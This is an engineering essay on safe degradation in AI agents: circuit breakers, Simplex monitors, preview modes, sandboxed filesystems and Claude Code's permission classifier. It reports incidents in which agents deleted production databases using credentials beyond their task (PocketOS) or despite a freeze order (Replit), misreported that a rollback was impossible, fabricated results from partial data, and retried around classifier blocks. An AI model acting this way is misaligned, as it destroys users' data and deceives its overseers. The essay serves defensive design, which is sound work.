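# Safe degradation in AI systems: preview modes, component isolation and removal of sensitive fields

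## What it means for an AI system to degrade safely

An AI system degrades safely when it keeps working after part of it fails, but with less power to do harm. The idea comes from reliability engineering, where engineers assume that parts will break and decide beforehand what the remaining parts should do. An AI system can restrict itself mainly in three ways: computing its actions without carrying them out, cutting one component off from the others, and withholding sensitive data from a component that has become unreliable.

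### Agents, tool calls and side effects

Most of these systems are agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling software tools in a loop. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the agency wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the usual parts: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. At each turn, the model reads the task and the record of everything so far, then writes text. If the text is a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments ("look up account 4417"), an ordinary program outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the record. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call.

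Tool use can go wrong at several steps. According to *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), the agent has to pick the right tool, build valid arguments, handle the result and judge whether that evidence is good enough to act on. The model only writes requests, and the surrounding program carries out actions such as deletions and payments. The program can therefore restrict the agent by holding a request back, refusing it or trimming the data returned to the model.

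A side effect is a change that an action makes outside the agent, such as a deleted file, a payment or a sent message. Looking up a record normally has none. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of how agents detect tool faults, treats the log of tool calls, rather than the agent's prose around them, as the record of what the agent did. After a failure, the agent may report a booking that the log does not contain.

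### Preventing, containing and recovering

The standard vocabulary of failure comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. For example, a bug in a thermostat's code is a fault, the wrong temperature it stores is an error, and the cold house is the failure. The cold house is then a fault for the plumbing, and the pipes freeze. Failures spread through computer systems in the same way, from each component to the ones that depend on it.

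Engineers can intervene at different points along that chain. Wiring rules prevent a fire, a fire door keeps it in one room, and builders repair the room afterwards. Failure containment is like the fire door, because it limits how far damage spreads but doesn't make a failure less likely. *System Resilience*, a page in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, lists containment separately even from continuing to operate. That separation is right, since a fire door can stop a fire from spreading even when the whole building has to close. Google's chapter on designing for resilience also distinguishes withstanding a breakage from fixing the system afterwards.

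The blast radius of a failure is everything it can damage. Google compares limiting it to building a ship with compartments, so that one hole does not sink the ship. A failure domain is a set of components that one fault can bring down together. Two copies of a file on the same disk share a failure domain, so the second copy does not protect against the disk failing.

A system can respond to a failure in three ways. It can stop in a safe state, as a lift does when it loses the electric current that holds its brake open and springs clamp the brake shut. It can continue with reduced function, which engineers call graceful degradation. Google's example is Gmail's simple HTML mode, which drops the elaborate styling and search suggestions but still lets people open their mail. Or the system can continue in full on a backup, as a server does when one of two mirrored disks fails and it reads everything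 from the other. Avižienis and colleagues warn that because a backup hides the fault, it can also hide the steady loss of spare parts until none remain.

Stopping works only where a safe stopped state exists. A lift has one, but an aircraft in flight does not. An agent that has cancelled a traveller's old booking and not yet made the new one is closer to the aircraft, because stopping then would leave the traveller with no booking.

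A degraded mode is a predefined state in which a system does less or has less authority because something has failed or is under suspicion. Avižienis and colleagues give slow service, limited service and emergency service as examples. Defining the mode in advance matters because, as Google observes, an overloaded system without such a plan will most likely break at its weakest point rather than its safest.

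An AI system can lose function without losing authority. For example, an agent that has lost its memory but can still send payments has not degraded safely. AWS's *AGENTREL01-BP02 Establish modular, fault-isolated layers* recommends that builders of agents define a fallback for every degraded state: the current session's context in place of long-term memory, another model in place of the primary one, or a cached answer in place of a fresh search. It also recommends that operators turn off an unreliable tool and leave the rest of the agent running. This is sound advice for keeping an agent available, but only turning off a tool leaves the agent less able to do damage, and only if that tool was dangerous.

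### Failing open and failing closed

When a check cannot run, a system that fails closed blocks the action, and a system that fails open lets it through. Electric door locks pose the same choice. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a US National Institutes of Health bulletin for the agency's research buildings, calls a lock "fail safe" if it opens when it loses power and "fail secure" if it stays shut. If a fire cuts the power, rescuers can walk straight through a fail-safe door but need a key or a tool to open a fail-secure one, which delays them. However, a thief who can cut the power can also walk through the fail-safe door, while the fail-secure door stays locked. The Construction Specifier's *Fail safe vs. fail secure* raises the same concern about buildings left open whenever the power fails.

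NIH prefers doors that fail closed in most places, except where people must get in quickly during an emergency. "Fail open" and "fail closed" describe entry from the outside. Most electromechanical locksets let people out at any time, so a designer can block entry during a failure and still leave the exit free. Software often allows a similar split. A system that has lost its permission service might keep showing public pages but refuse every change.

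An access control list, the table that records who may use what, is the software version of a lock. According to Google, if the list fails to load, a system built for availability defaults to "allow all" and one built for security defaults to "deny all". Google leaves the choice to each organisation, but tells it to first settle the minimum security it will not give up, and then look for reliability within that limit.

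"Fail safe" can mean opposite things. In the lock trade it means failing open, but the Australian Signals Directorate uses "fail-safe by default" for an agent that stops and passes the matter to a human reviewer, which is failing closed. The terms "open" and "closed" avoid this ambiguity.

### Three kinds of damage

Preview mode is a degraded mode in which a system computes and shows its actions without carrying them out, which limits what a failing system can change. An isolation boundary limits what the system can reach by enforcing restrictions on what a component can read, write, call or exhaust. Redaction limits what the system can reveal by removing or masking sensitive fields, such as a card number, a diagnosis or an access key, before the data reaches a component, a person or a log. These limits correspond fairly closely to older concerns in the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues: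 integrity (no improper alterations), error propagation between components, and confidentiality (no unauthorised disclosure).

Isolation cannot replace preview modes and the removal of sensitive fields. A component that reaches nothing cannot change or reveal anything, but it is also useless. Whatever an agent must reach to do its job stays exposed, so the other two restrictions have to protect it.

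The Australian guidance describes an update agent that needs write access across a company's file systems to install patches. A user asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. An access boundary could protect the logs, as the guidance recommends elsewhere, but it could not prevent a bad patch from damaging the program files, which the agent must be able to overwrite. Redaction would not help, since the harm involves no secret. A preview would show someone the change before it happened.

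Preview mode also has limits, as another scenario in the guidance shows. An agent sorts customer-support tickets using a third-party scheduling component. An attacker takes over that component and moves from there into neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Putting the support agent into preview mode would hold back only its own actions. The neighbouring agents would keep paying out, and only a boundary between the agents would limit that damage.

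The guidance's example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings illustrates disclosure. Suppose the bot has to find a free hour for twelve people. It must read all twelve calendars, so isolation cannot keep them from it, and reading changes nothing, so there is no change to preview. If the bot's answer mentions a meeting called "redundancies, second round", the harm is complete as soon as a colleague reads it. Removing the titles and leaving the busy times would prevent this and still let the bot find a free hour.

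### How an agent differs from an ordinary service

Engineers developed these ideas for services that respond to failure predictably. A conventional program with the wrong password receives an error and stops or tries again, whereas an AI agent chooses its own way around an obstacle.

In April 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account that appears in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. The agent, a Cursor coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, searched for another credential and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also gave authority over everything else on the hosting platform. The agent used it to delete a storage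 volume, guessing that this would affect only the test environment. The volume held both the production database and the backups, so a single call, which took nine seconds, deleted both.

*Gone in 9 seconds*, in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reports that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules at the time. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* concludes that rules in prompts do not work as enforceable controls. Early reports said the company had fallen back on a three-month-old backup, but Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered. All of this rests on the account of one founder with reason to blame his suppliers, but the mechanism does not depend on how he divides the blame. The token permitted the deletion, and nobody had written the path that led to it. The designer of a degraded mode for a conventional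 service can read the code and list what the service will try next. An agent may respond to a closed path by searching for another, so its degraded mode has to remove authority, not just a tool.

The same flexibility is often useful, but an operator cannot count on an agent either to work around a failed tool or to give up. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested agents on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to software. One agent quickly switched to another approach when denied a tool for fetching events, and scored 9.4 out of 10. On a different task, the same agent reported that its map search was unavailable and offered alternatives. *ComplexMCP* (2026), by contrast, found that models, notably GPT-5, abandoned tasks after temporary tool errors and explained the failure fluently instead of trying a fallback.

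The other difference is that an agent's wrong output looks like correct output. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks using real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. Across 2,100 faulted runs, the agents recovered correctly in 46% and gave a confident wrong answer in 17%, ranging from 6% to 26% by model. The type of fault mattered more than the model. Agents honestly reported failure in 78% of runs where a tool refused access outright, but fabricated an answer in 38% of runs where a tool returned a plausible fragment of the data. One agent reported total revenue "across all rows" as 32,000.00 after adding up only the half of the rows it received; the true figure was $48,750.

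None of the four models was among the strongest of 2026, and the fabrication rates may not apply to those that were. DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated least overall, still did so in 27% of its runs with partial data. The fabrication seems to result from how agents first respond to bad data. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed results, the agent retried the call at most once and then based its answer on what it had.

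Ordinary software also returns wrong numbers without reporting an error, so AI systems differ from it in degree. But many of the tools reliability engineers use to detect failures, including circuit breakers, count errors and delays, so they miss a fabricated total that arrives on time and without an error code. AWS's *Graceful degradation and configuration management* describes a related case where an agent's context (the text the model can take in at once) fills up and the agent's output worsens with no warning signal.

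### An invented refund agent

A hypothetical customer-service agent for an online shop illustrates these parts. It consists of a language model, a program that runs the loop, and four tools.

| Tool | Input | Result | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read message | Message number | The customer's text and address | None |
| Look up account | Email address or order number | The account record | None |
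| Issue refund | Order number and amount | Confirmation from the payment provider | Money leaves the shop |
| Send email | Recipient, subject and text | Confirmation of sending | A person receives a message |

The account record holds the customer's name, postal address, order history and card number, and free-text notes by the shop's staff. The loop program stores a separate credential for each tool and does not pass it to the model. The model's context holds the shop's instructions, the current message and the results of the calls so far, so it mixes text from strangers with text from the shop. The loop program also logs every call, with its arguments and result, and the staff can read the log.

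## Switching into and out of a degraded mode

Suppose the payment provider behind the shop's refund tool stops responding. Every refund call hangs until it times out, the agent tries again, and other customers' conversations queue behind the same dead connection. Engineers commonly handle this with a circuit breaker, a software switch that stops calls to a failing component, later tests whether it has recovered, and resumes calls if it has.

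### The circuit breaker

Michael Nygard popularised the pattern in his book *Release It!*, and *Circuit Breaker* (2014) builds a small one in code. The program wraps the risky call in an object that counts failures and is always in one of three states:

1. Closed. Calls go through. Each timeout adds one to a counter, and each success sets the counter back to zero.
2. Open. Once the counter reaches a threshold, five in the example, every further call returns an error at once and the component receives nothing.
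3. Half-open. After a waiting period, one call goes through as a trial. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the waiting period starts again.

The terms "open" and "closed" for circuit breakers come from electrical wiring, where an open circuit carries no current. The words have the opposite meaning for locks, so an open breaker, which blocks calls, fails closed.

Some errors should not count towards opening the breaker. If the agent looks up an order number that doesn't exist, "no such order" is a correct answer from a working tool. Other errors deserve different weights. *Circuit Breaker* suggests, for instance, tolerating ten timeouts but only three failed connections. The caller also needs a fallback while the breaker is open, such as queuing a card authorisation for later or showing slightly outdated data.

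AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* applies the pattern to agents and recommends a breaker for every external dependency. Its example thresholds are a 50% error rate within 60 seconds and five consecutive timeouts, with a recovery attempt every 30 seconds. The two thresholds catch different faults. A tool that fails on every second call reaches a 50% error rate but never fails five times in a row. The error rate is unreliable when traffic is low. An agent that makes two calls in a minute reaches 50% with a single failure, so an operator should also set a minimum number of calls.

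AWS also recommends keeping the breaker's state in a store that every agent can read. When one copy of the refund agent finds that the provider is down, the other copies can stop calling it without each going through five timeouts. But one mistaken trip then stops refunds in every copy.

The recovery attempt needs more care with an agent than with a web page. In the simple design, the next call, whatever it is, serves as the recovery attempt. That is harmless for an account look-up, but a refund moves a customer's money, and if it times out, the shop doesn't know whether the payment went through. The loop program could instead check the status of an old refund with the provider. This is safer but tests less, because a provider may answer queries while its payments are still failing.

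While the circuit breaker is open, AWS recommends falling back first to an equivalent tool, then to reduced functionality, then to a person, and telling users when quality has dropped. A substitute tool can introduce new dangers if it lacks the original's checks.

### Why leaving should be harder than entering

Suppose the breaker closes after one successful trial, and the provider is failing half its calls. Half the trials then succeed, and each success sends the full traffic back to a provider that cannot handle it. The error rate passes 50% again and the breaker reopens. As this cycle repeats, the agent tells one customer that refunds are working and the next that they aren't.

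A thermostat can turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that the boiler doesn't keep switching on and off when the room is around 20. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* likewise uses separate tests for opening and closing the breaker. The breaker opens after a specified number of failures within an interval, so occasional errors don't trip it. It closes only after a specified number of successes in a row, and a single failure during the trial period reopens it immediately.

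Requiring a tool to pass five trials in a row before it returns to use keeps out most failing tools and delays few healthy ones. A tool that fails half its calls passes one trial with probability 50%, but five in a row with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A healthy tool that fails 1% of its calls still passes all five 95% of the time.

Even five successful trials can mislead, because the open breaker has taken load off the provider, which is most likely to work when it is least busy. Restoring a tenth of the traffic first, and then the rest, would test the provider under conditions closer to those in which it failed.

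A successful trial call also doesn't show that a tool is safe to restore if it was shut off because of harm rather than downtime. If staff shut off the refund tool because the agent was refunding the wrong customers, every trial call will succeed because the provider was never down. Someone has to find out why the agent chose the wrong customers before staff turn the tool back on. *Circuit Breaker* recommends that operations staff be able to trip and reset a breaker by hand. For a breaker that guards against harmful actions, a manual reset is the better default.

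### Simplex: switching while recovery is still possible

A circuit breaker trips only after it has counted several failures. That is tolerable for timeouts, but not for a drone, where a single failure can mean a crash. Control engineers use the Simplex architecture for such systems, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, slower one that engineers have proved safe. A monitor lets the first controller run for as long as the second could still recover the system.

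*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the terms needed to make this exact. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. The recoverable set, R, contains those admissible states from which the simple controller can take over and keep the system inside R for ever. Now let x be the current state and Δ the time between the monitor's checks. The monitor may leave the untrusted controller in charge only if

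every state reachable from x within Δ lies in R.

If any reachable state lies outside R, the monitor must switch immediately, while x is still recoverable. At every check, the system is therefore either certain to stay in R until the next check or already run by a controller that will keep it there, so it never enters an inadmissible state.

For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If there is a wall ahead, the edge of the recoverable set at that speed is 25 metres from the wall. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the untrusted controller can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, then by the next check the car could be 2.0 metres closer and moving at 20.3 metres per second, which needs 25.8 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore apply the brakes if the car is within 27.8 metres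 of the wall at a check. At 26 metres, the car is still recoverable, but it may not be by the next check if the monitor waits.

Calculating every reachable state is often too slow, so designers use shortcuts. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common one, which is to multiply the fastest rate at which the state can change by the length of a time step, shrink R by that margin, and switch whenever the state leaves the smaller set. In an example from *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the recoverable set is an ellipsoid containing the states x for which xᵀPx < 1, where P is a matrix that engineers work out in advance. The monitor then only has to calculate xᵀPx and compare it with 1.

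Recent work applies the architecture to learned controllers, whose behaviour engineers cannot verify in advance. In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) tested it on a drone patrolling a model city. An off-the-shelf controller flew the route quickly but overshot at speed and hit obstacles. A controller learned from data sometimes swung dangerously wide of a figure-of-eight course. Both flew safely most of the time, so banning them would have ruled out a lot of safe flying. With the monitor in place, the drone stayed safe in simulation and on real hardware, even when the researchers injected bugs into the fast controller. The case study assumed fixed, known obstacles, no wind and accurate position estimates.

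Desai and colleagues also designed their system to switch back to the fast controller. The safe controller must bring the drone into a stricter "safer" region inside the safe one before the monitor returns control. The gap between the two regions works like the gap between a thermostat's on and off temperatures. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses time instead, and keeps the safe controller in control until the system has stabilised. Both designs make the degraded mode harder to leave than to enter.

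How early the monitor switches depends on how well engineers know the safe region R. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares ways to derive the switching rule. Some designers prepare algebraic conditions in advance, which the monitor uses to check one control period ahead. These conditions take little computation, but if the description of R is too cautious, the monitor takes control from the fast controller unnecessarily. Other designers have the system verify proposed commands as it runs and fall back on a stored safe plan if verification runs out of time.

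Simplex protects only against faults in the untrusted controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the guarantee depends on the monitor and the safe controller both executing correctly. This is a reason to run a software agent's monitor outside the agent's reach, with credentials the agent cannot use and settings it cannot edit.

An agent has no equations of motion, so nobody can calculate its recoverable set the way an engineer can for a car, but the condition still applies. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups went from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one in a single call. Because the call succeeded, a breaker counting errors over 60 seconds would have counted none. Only a check on the proposed action before it ran could have prevented the deletion. For an agent that rebooks travellers, meeting the condition would mean keeping the old booking until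 the new one is held. For the refund agent, the loop program could add each proposed refund to the day's total and hand over to a person if the sum would exceed an amount the shop can afford to lose.

### Claude Code's return to manual approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a published rule for entering a degraded mode. In its "auto mode", a second model called the classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run and blocks those it judges dangerous, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. The total persists for the session, so an agent that alternates harmless actions with blocked ones can still trigger the pause, even though it never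 reaches three in a row.

The rule for unattended runs has changed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described an unattended run as ending when it reached the threshold for blocked actions, since nobody could answer a prompt. Under the newer rule in Anthropic's *permission modes*, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. A few mistaken blocks therefore don't end a long job, but there is also no limit on how often an unattended agent can try. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases of overreach, the classifier let 17% through. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, a dangerous action would have a 43% chance of getting through within three attempts and 84% within ten. The limit matters more when nobody is watching, so operators who rely on unattended runs should set one separately.

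A mistaken block is much rarer. Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. If errors are independent, three particular actions in a row are all falsely blocked with probability

0.004 × 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.000000064,

or 6.4 in 100 million. An agent would take about 15.7 million actions, on average, to meet its first such run. Twenty false blocks in total would take 20/0.004 = 5,000 actions on average, so in one session of 500 actions the user should expect about two. On these figures, false blocks alone should almost never trigger the switch.

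But errors are not independent, because the agent retries. After a block, Claude receives a reason and looks for another way to reach the same goal. The same classifier then judges the new attempt, still without the facts it lacked the first time. If it mistook the company's own storage for someone else's, it will probably make the same mistake about the next upload. Suppose that after a false block, the next attempt has a 50% chance of being falsely blocked too. The probability of three false blocks in a row, starting at a given action, is then 0.004 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 1,000, which is over 15,000 times the figure for independent errors. The 50% is only an illustration, but Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier is missing context about the user's infrastructure.

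This clustering makes the rule more useful. Three blocks in a row are strong evidence of a systematic problem, whether the agent is pushing towards a bad outcome or the classifier has misunderstood the setting, and a person can resolve either one. Five consecutive timeouts are also strong evidence, because a healthy tool would almost never time out that many times in a row by chance, while a tool that is down would do so immediately.

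Leaving the degraded mode is much easier than entering it. Three blocks trigger the mode, but the user can resume auto mode with one click by approving the prompted action. This approval is often reflexive, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A stricter exit would require the user to supply the missing context, or would continue the prompts until several actions had passed without trouble.

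When the classifier gives no verdict, Anthropic says Claude Code fails closed by blocking the action. If this happens because a separate safety check refused the classifier's request, the denial doesn't count towards the three-denial or twenty-denial limit. That is sensible, since a classifier that cannot run provides no evidence about the agent.

### Failures that produce no errors

All these counters depend on something registering a failure. In a gray failure, a component works badly while its monitoring systems report that it is healthy. The term comes from cloud computing, where a server may answer health checks promptly but still drop users' requests.

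Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied such failures in one personal-assistant system built on language models. The system ran about 40 scheduled jobs, used eight model providers and sent its results over WhatsApp and Discord. It had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks on its configuration and behaviour. Wu collected every incident from 9 April to 2 June 2026 that reached production, stayed silent while all the automated indicators were green, and later received a full written analysis. Across these 22 incidents, an error signal failed to reach a person in usable form at least 28 times.

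Eight of the incidents came from skipped operational steps or diagnostic tools that could not detect the problem, and five from errors that a layer of software suppressed or reported without their cause. Four came from false design assumptions and one from a quirk of the operating environment. In the remaining four, which Wu calls "fail-plausible", the system turned an internal error into fluent, believable but false output.

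In one of these, a malformed character in a scraped web page cut a request short, and the server returned an error. A logging function wrote the error message into the data stream, so the system cached it with the day's findings. The next model, whose task was to find themes in those findings, wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. A circuit breaker would not have caught this. Kaynar and colleagues produced the same kind of fabrication by injecting faults, but this one occurred in a working system.

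In another incident, the agent wrote "task complete" notes into a file that happened to control the runtime's heartbeat, a routine in which the model confirms that nothing needs attention. For 13 hours, the model answered every message from the user with the heartbeat's standard acknowledgement. The messaging gateway removed these replies, as it was designed to, so the user received nothing and no component reported a fault.

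Breakers can also make failures harder to diagnose. An evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "502: Bad Gateway". The breaker on the main model provider had opened during the day, so the daytime jobs had moved to a free fallback provider and used up its quota by evening. The first error message included this information, but three layers of software each discarded part of it before it reached a person.

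Wu estimates that a person reading the system's output eventually caught about 70% of the silent failures. The automated checks were better at stopping repeats than at anticipating new faults. Of 15 incidents that Wu re-examined, the checks already in place would have fully caught none, while those added afterwards would block 13 from recurring. Some of the checks had never worked. For months, an automated audit had been running 67 of them as empty commands and recording each as a pass. Wu discovered this only when he deliberately broke something that a new check was meant to catch and the check still passed.

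The study covers a single system on a single computer, so its proportions are not estimates for agents in general. Wu and an AI collaborator, Claude, ran the system, classified the incidents and wrote the paper, and nobody independent checked the classification. The 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The near-zero score for unit tests is partly a selection effect, as Wu acknowledges, because a fault that the tests caught never became a silent incident. The study also omits failures that were still silent when it ended. The mechanisms are more convincing than the numbers because each incident has a traceable chain of ordinary steps that caused it.

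### Choosing a signal and a threshold

An operator can switch modes in response to four kinds of signal. An invariant is a condition that should always hold, and an anomaly score measures how far behaviour departs from normal.

| Signal | Trigger in the refund agent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error counts | Five refund calls in a row time out | A refund to the wrong person, which succeeds |
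| Invariant checks | Refunds on one order exceed its price | Any harm for which nobody wrote a rule |
| Anomaly scores | Forty refunds in an hour instead of four | Harm that resembles ordinary work |
| Human reports | A customer receives an email about someone else's order | Harm that nobody sees, and all the damage before the first complaint |

Error counts are quick and easy to collect, and they suit breakers meant to protect availability. Invariants give the clearest grounds for switching, because a violation such as a refund larger than the order is wrong whatever caused it. The checks in Wu's study performed poorly, which suggests that rules should not guard only against known causes. A rule about outcomes requires less foresight. For example, "every customer message gets a non-empty reply" would have exposed the 13-hour silence even if nobody had thought of the heartbeat file.

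Anomaly scores can catch what no rule describes, but most of their alarms are false when real harm is rare. Suppose a score for the refund agent were as accurate as Claude Code's classifier, and one action in 10,000 were dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, it would flag about 40 harmless ones and have an 83% chance of flagging the dangerous one, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Human reports are usually more trustworthy, but they almost always come later, too late to stop a fast failure. They are often the only way to discover a slow one, so the path from a complaint to the breaker should be short.

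Whether a 2% suspicion justifies a restriction depends on what each mistake costs. Let q be the probability that something really is wrong, C the cost of restricting the agent needlessly, and L the loss from letting a faulty agent carry on. Restricting is the cheaper choice when qL is greater than (1 − q)C, which rearranges to

q > C / (C + L).

Each tool should have its own threshold for switching to a degraded mode, because the costs of a needless switch and of a real fault differ between tools. If a needless switch to manual approval of refunds costs £20 in staff time and a real fault would lose £2,000, switching is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above 20/2,020, or about 1%. An alarm that is right only 2% of the time is therefore worth acting on. If suspending account look-ups would stall £200 worth of conversations and a faulty look-up would cause £50 worth of wrong answers,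 the threshold is 200/250, or 80%.

The formula understates the harm of false trips because it doesn't account for people disabling a trigger that annoys them, which removes its protection. Anthropic built auto mode partly because users had tired of constant prompts, and it reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting in a mode that skips all permission checks. Operators can limit this problem by reducing C as well as by raising the threshold. Holding refunds for approval disrupts much less than shutting down the whole agent, so an operator can do it on much weaker evidence.

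## Preview mode: computing an action without carrying it out

To hold a refund for approval, the shop's loop program has to show staff what the refund would do without sending it. System administrators have long used dry runs for this purpose. A dry run computes the effects of one action and stops before carrying it out. Preview mode does this for every risky action. The step that carries out a previewed action is called the commit.

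### Dry runs in system administration

Terraform, a tool that sets up servers, networks and databases from a written configuration, splits each change into two commands. The "plan" command compares existing resources' current settings with the configuration and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. The "apply" command then makes the changes. If an administrator edits a database setting that the cloud provider cannot alter on a running database, the plan shows that Terraform would destroy the database and create an empty one, which the administrator might not have guessed from the one-line edit.

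A plan can't show everything that will happen when it is applied. Some values, such as a new server's address, don't exist until the provider assigns them, so Terraform marks them "known after apply". The provider may also refuse a request that looked fine in the plan, for example because the account has reached its limit on servers. If that happens partway through the apply, the changes already made stay in place.

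Kubernetes, which runs software across a cluster of machines, can test a request on a live cluster with a server-side dry run. The server applies the cluster's real checks on permissions, field values and any rules the organisation has added, then returns the object it would have stored without storing it. This catches forbidden settings and invalid values. However, most of the work in Kubernetes begins after the server stores an object, when other programs in the cluster act on it. A dry run can therefore accept a request to run a program that needs more memory than any machine has free.

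Kubernetes requires the same permissions for a dry run as for the real request. The two requests differ only by a parameter, so an agent that can preview a deletion can also perform it by leaving the parameter out. For the dry run to serve as a degraded mode, a program outside the agent must hold the credentials and add the parameter to every request.

### Four kinds of preview for agents

An agent acts on many systems, and few of them offer a dry run this good. The table lists four kinds of preview, from least to most faithful.

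| Preview | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in words | The task and the model's context | A description of the steps the agent intends to take |
| Validation by the target system | The exact request, marked as a test | Acceptance or an error, sometimes with the resulting record |
| Execution on shadow state | The real commands, run on a private copy of files or data | A list of changes to the copy |
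| Held action | The exact request, ready to send | The same request, which a program later releases or cancels |

A written plan takes little effort to produce and can cover any action, but nothing forces the agent to follow it. The agent also may not know what its commands do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. An agent that doesn't notice damage afterwards could hardly have described it beforehand. Showing the user the exact command helps less than it seems to, because approving "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code that file contains.

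When the target system validates a request, it checks only whether it would accept that request. For example, a payment provider will accept a £40 refund even if it is going to the wrong customer.

Shadow state is a private copy or overlay of files or data to which the agent's changes are applied before they are committed. Because scripts actually run on the copy, the preview shows effects hidden in their code. The preview is misleading when the copy differs from the original. A script that needs a live service may fail on the copy but succeed in production, and a script that detects a test environment may behave differently there.

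A held action shows exactly what the program will send but not the consequences, and the agent has to continue without a reply. If the refund agent's email must quote the payment provider's confirmation number, the agent can't write the email until staff release the refund. Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) propose a way to reduce these interruptions in *NaSh*, a design for a command shell that accepts ordinary language. The shell would skip the held call and everything that depends on it, run the rest of the script, and ask the user only when nothing else could proceed. They expect this to replace four prompts with one on one data-analysis script.

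### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, who was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin posted about the incident publicly as it unfolded. He had told the agent to freeze all changes, but it ran a database command and erased records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

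Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X and called it unacceptable. He said the company had started separating development databases from production ones automatically, and that users could restore a whole project with one click. He also said Replit was working on a planning or chat-only mode, so that users could discuss changes without risking their code. Lemkin also posted the agent's own explanations, but these are model output and poor evidence of why it ran the command.

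A planning-only mode can enforce the kind of freeze Lemkin wanted. He had told the agent in conversation not to make changes, but it still had access to the database. A planning mode that switches off the agent's tools removes that access. However, the mode produces only a written plan, and the agent regains full access as soon as the user returns to building. Separate databases are the stronger remedy because they also protect the user while the agent is working. With them, the same command would have damaged a development copy instead of the live database.

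### Shadow state from read to abort

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between a coding agent and the disk. In one of their examples, an agent builds a project that contains a malicious component. During the build, the component's script tries to read the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, and to alter the settings of the user's command line. YoloFS handles the session in five steps:

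1. Read. YoloFS keeps a map that links each changed path to a staged file, to an original file elsewhere on the disk, or to nothing. Unchanged files come straight from the disk. When the script tries to read the SSH key, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user, who refuses.
2. Write. When the script opens the settings file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store and sends the write to the copy. To delete a file, YoloFS only marks its path as absent in the map. The agent sees the altered files, while the disk keeps the originals.
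3. Review. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another component. At the end, the user reviews whatever changes remain.
4. Commit. The user applies the staged changes to the disk. YoloFS rejects any attempt by the agent to do so.
5. Abort. YoloFS clears the map and the store. The disk needs no repair because it never changed.

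To test the review step, the researchers gave Claude Code 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 of them without being prompted to look for it. In the other 3, it judged the damage to be normal, as when an installer overwrote the project's configuration with production defaults. Those changes stayed staged, so a user could still have rejected them, but the experiment did not test whether users would. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects and stopped to ask the user in the other. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a deleted file is harder to notice in a list of 400 changes.

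Staging also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. It succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. Changes inside the project no longer needed advance approval because the user could reject them later.

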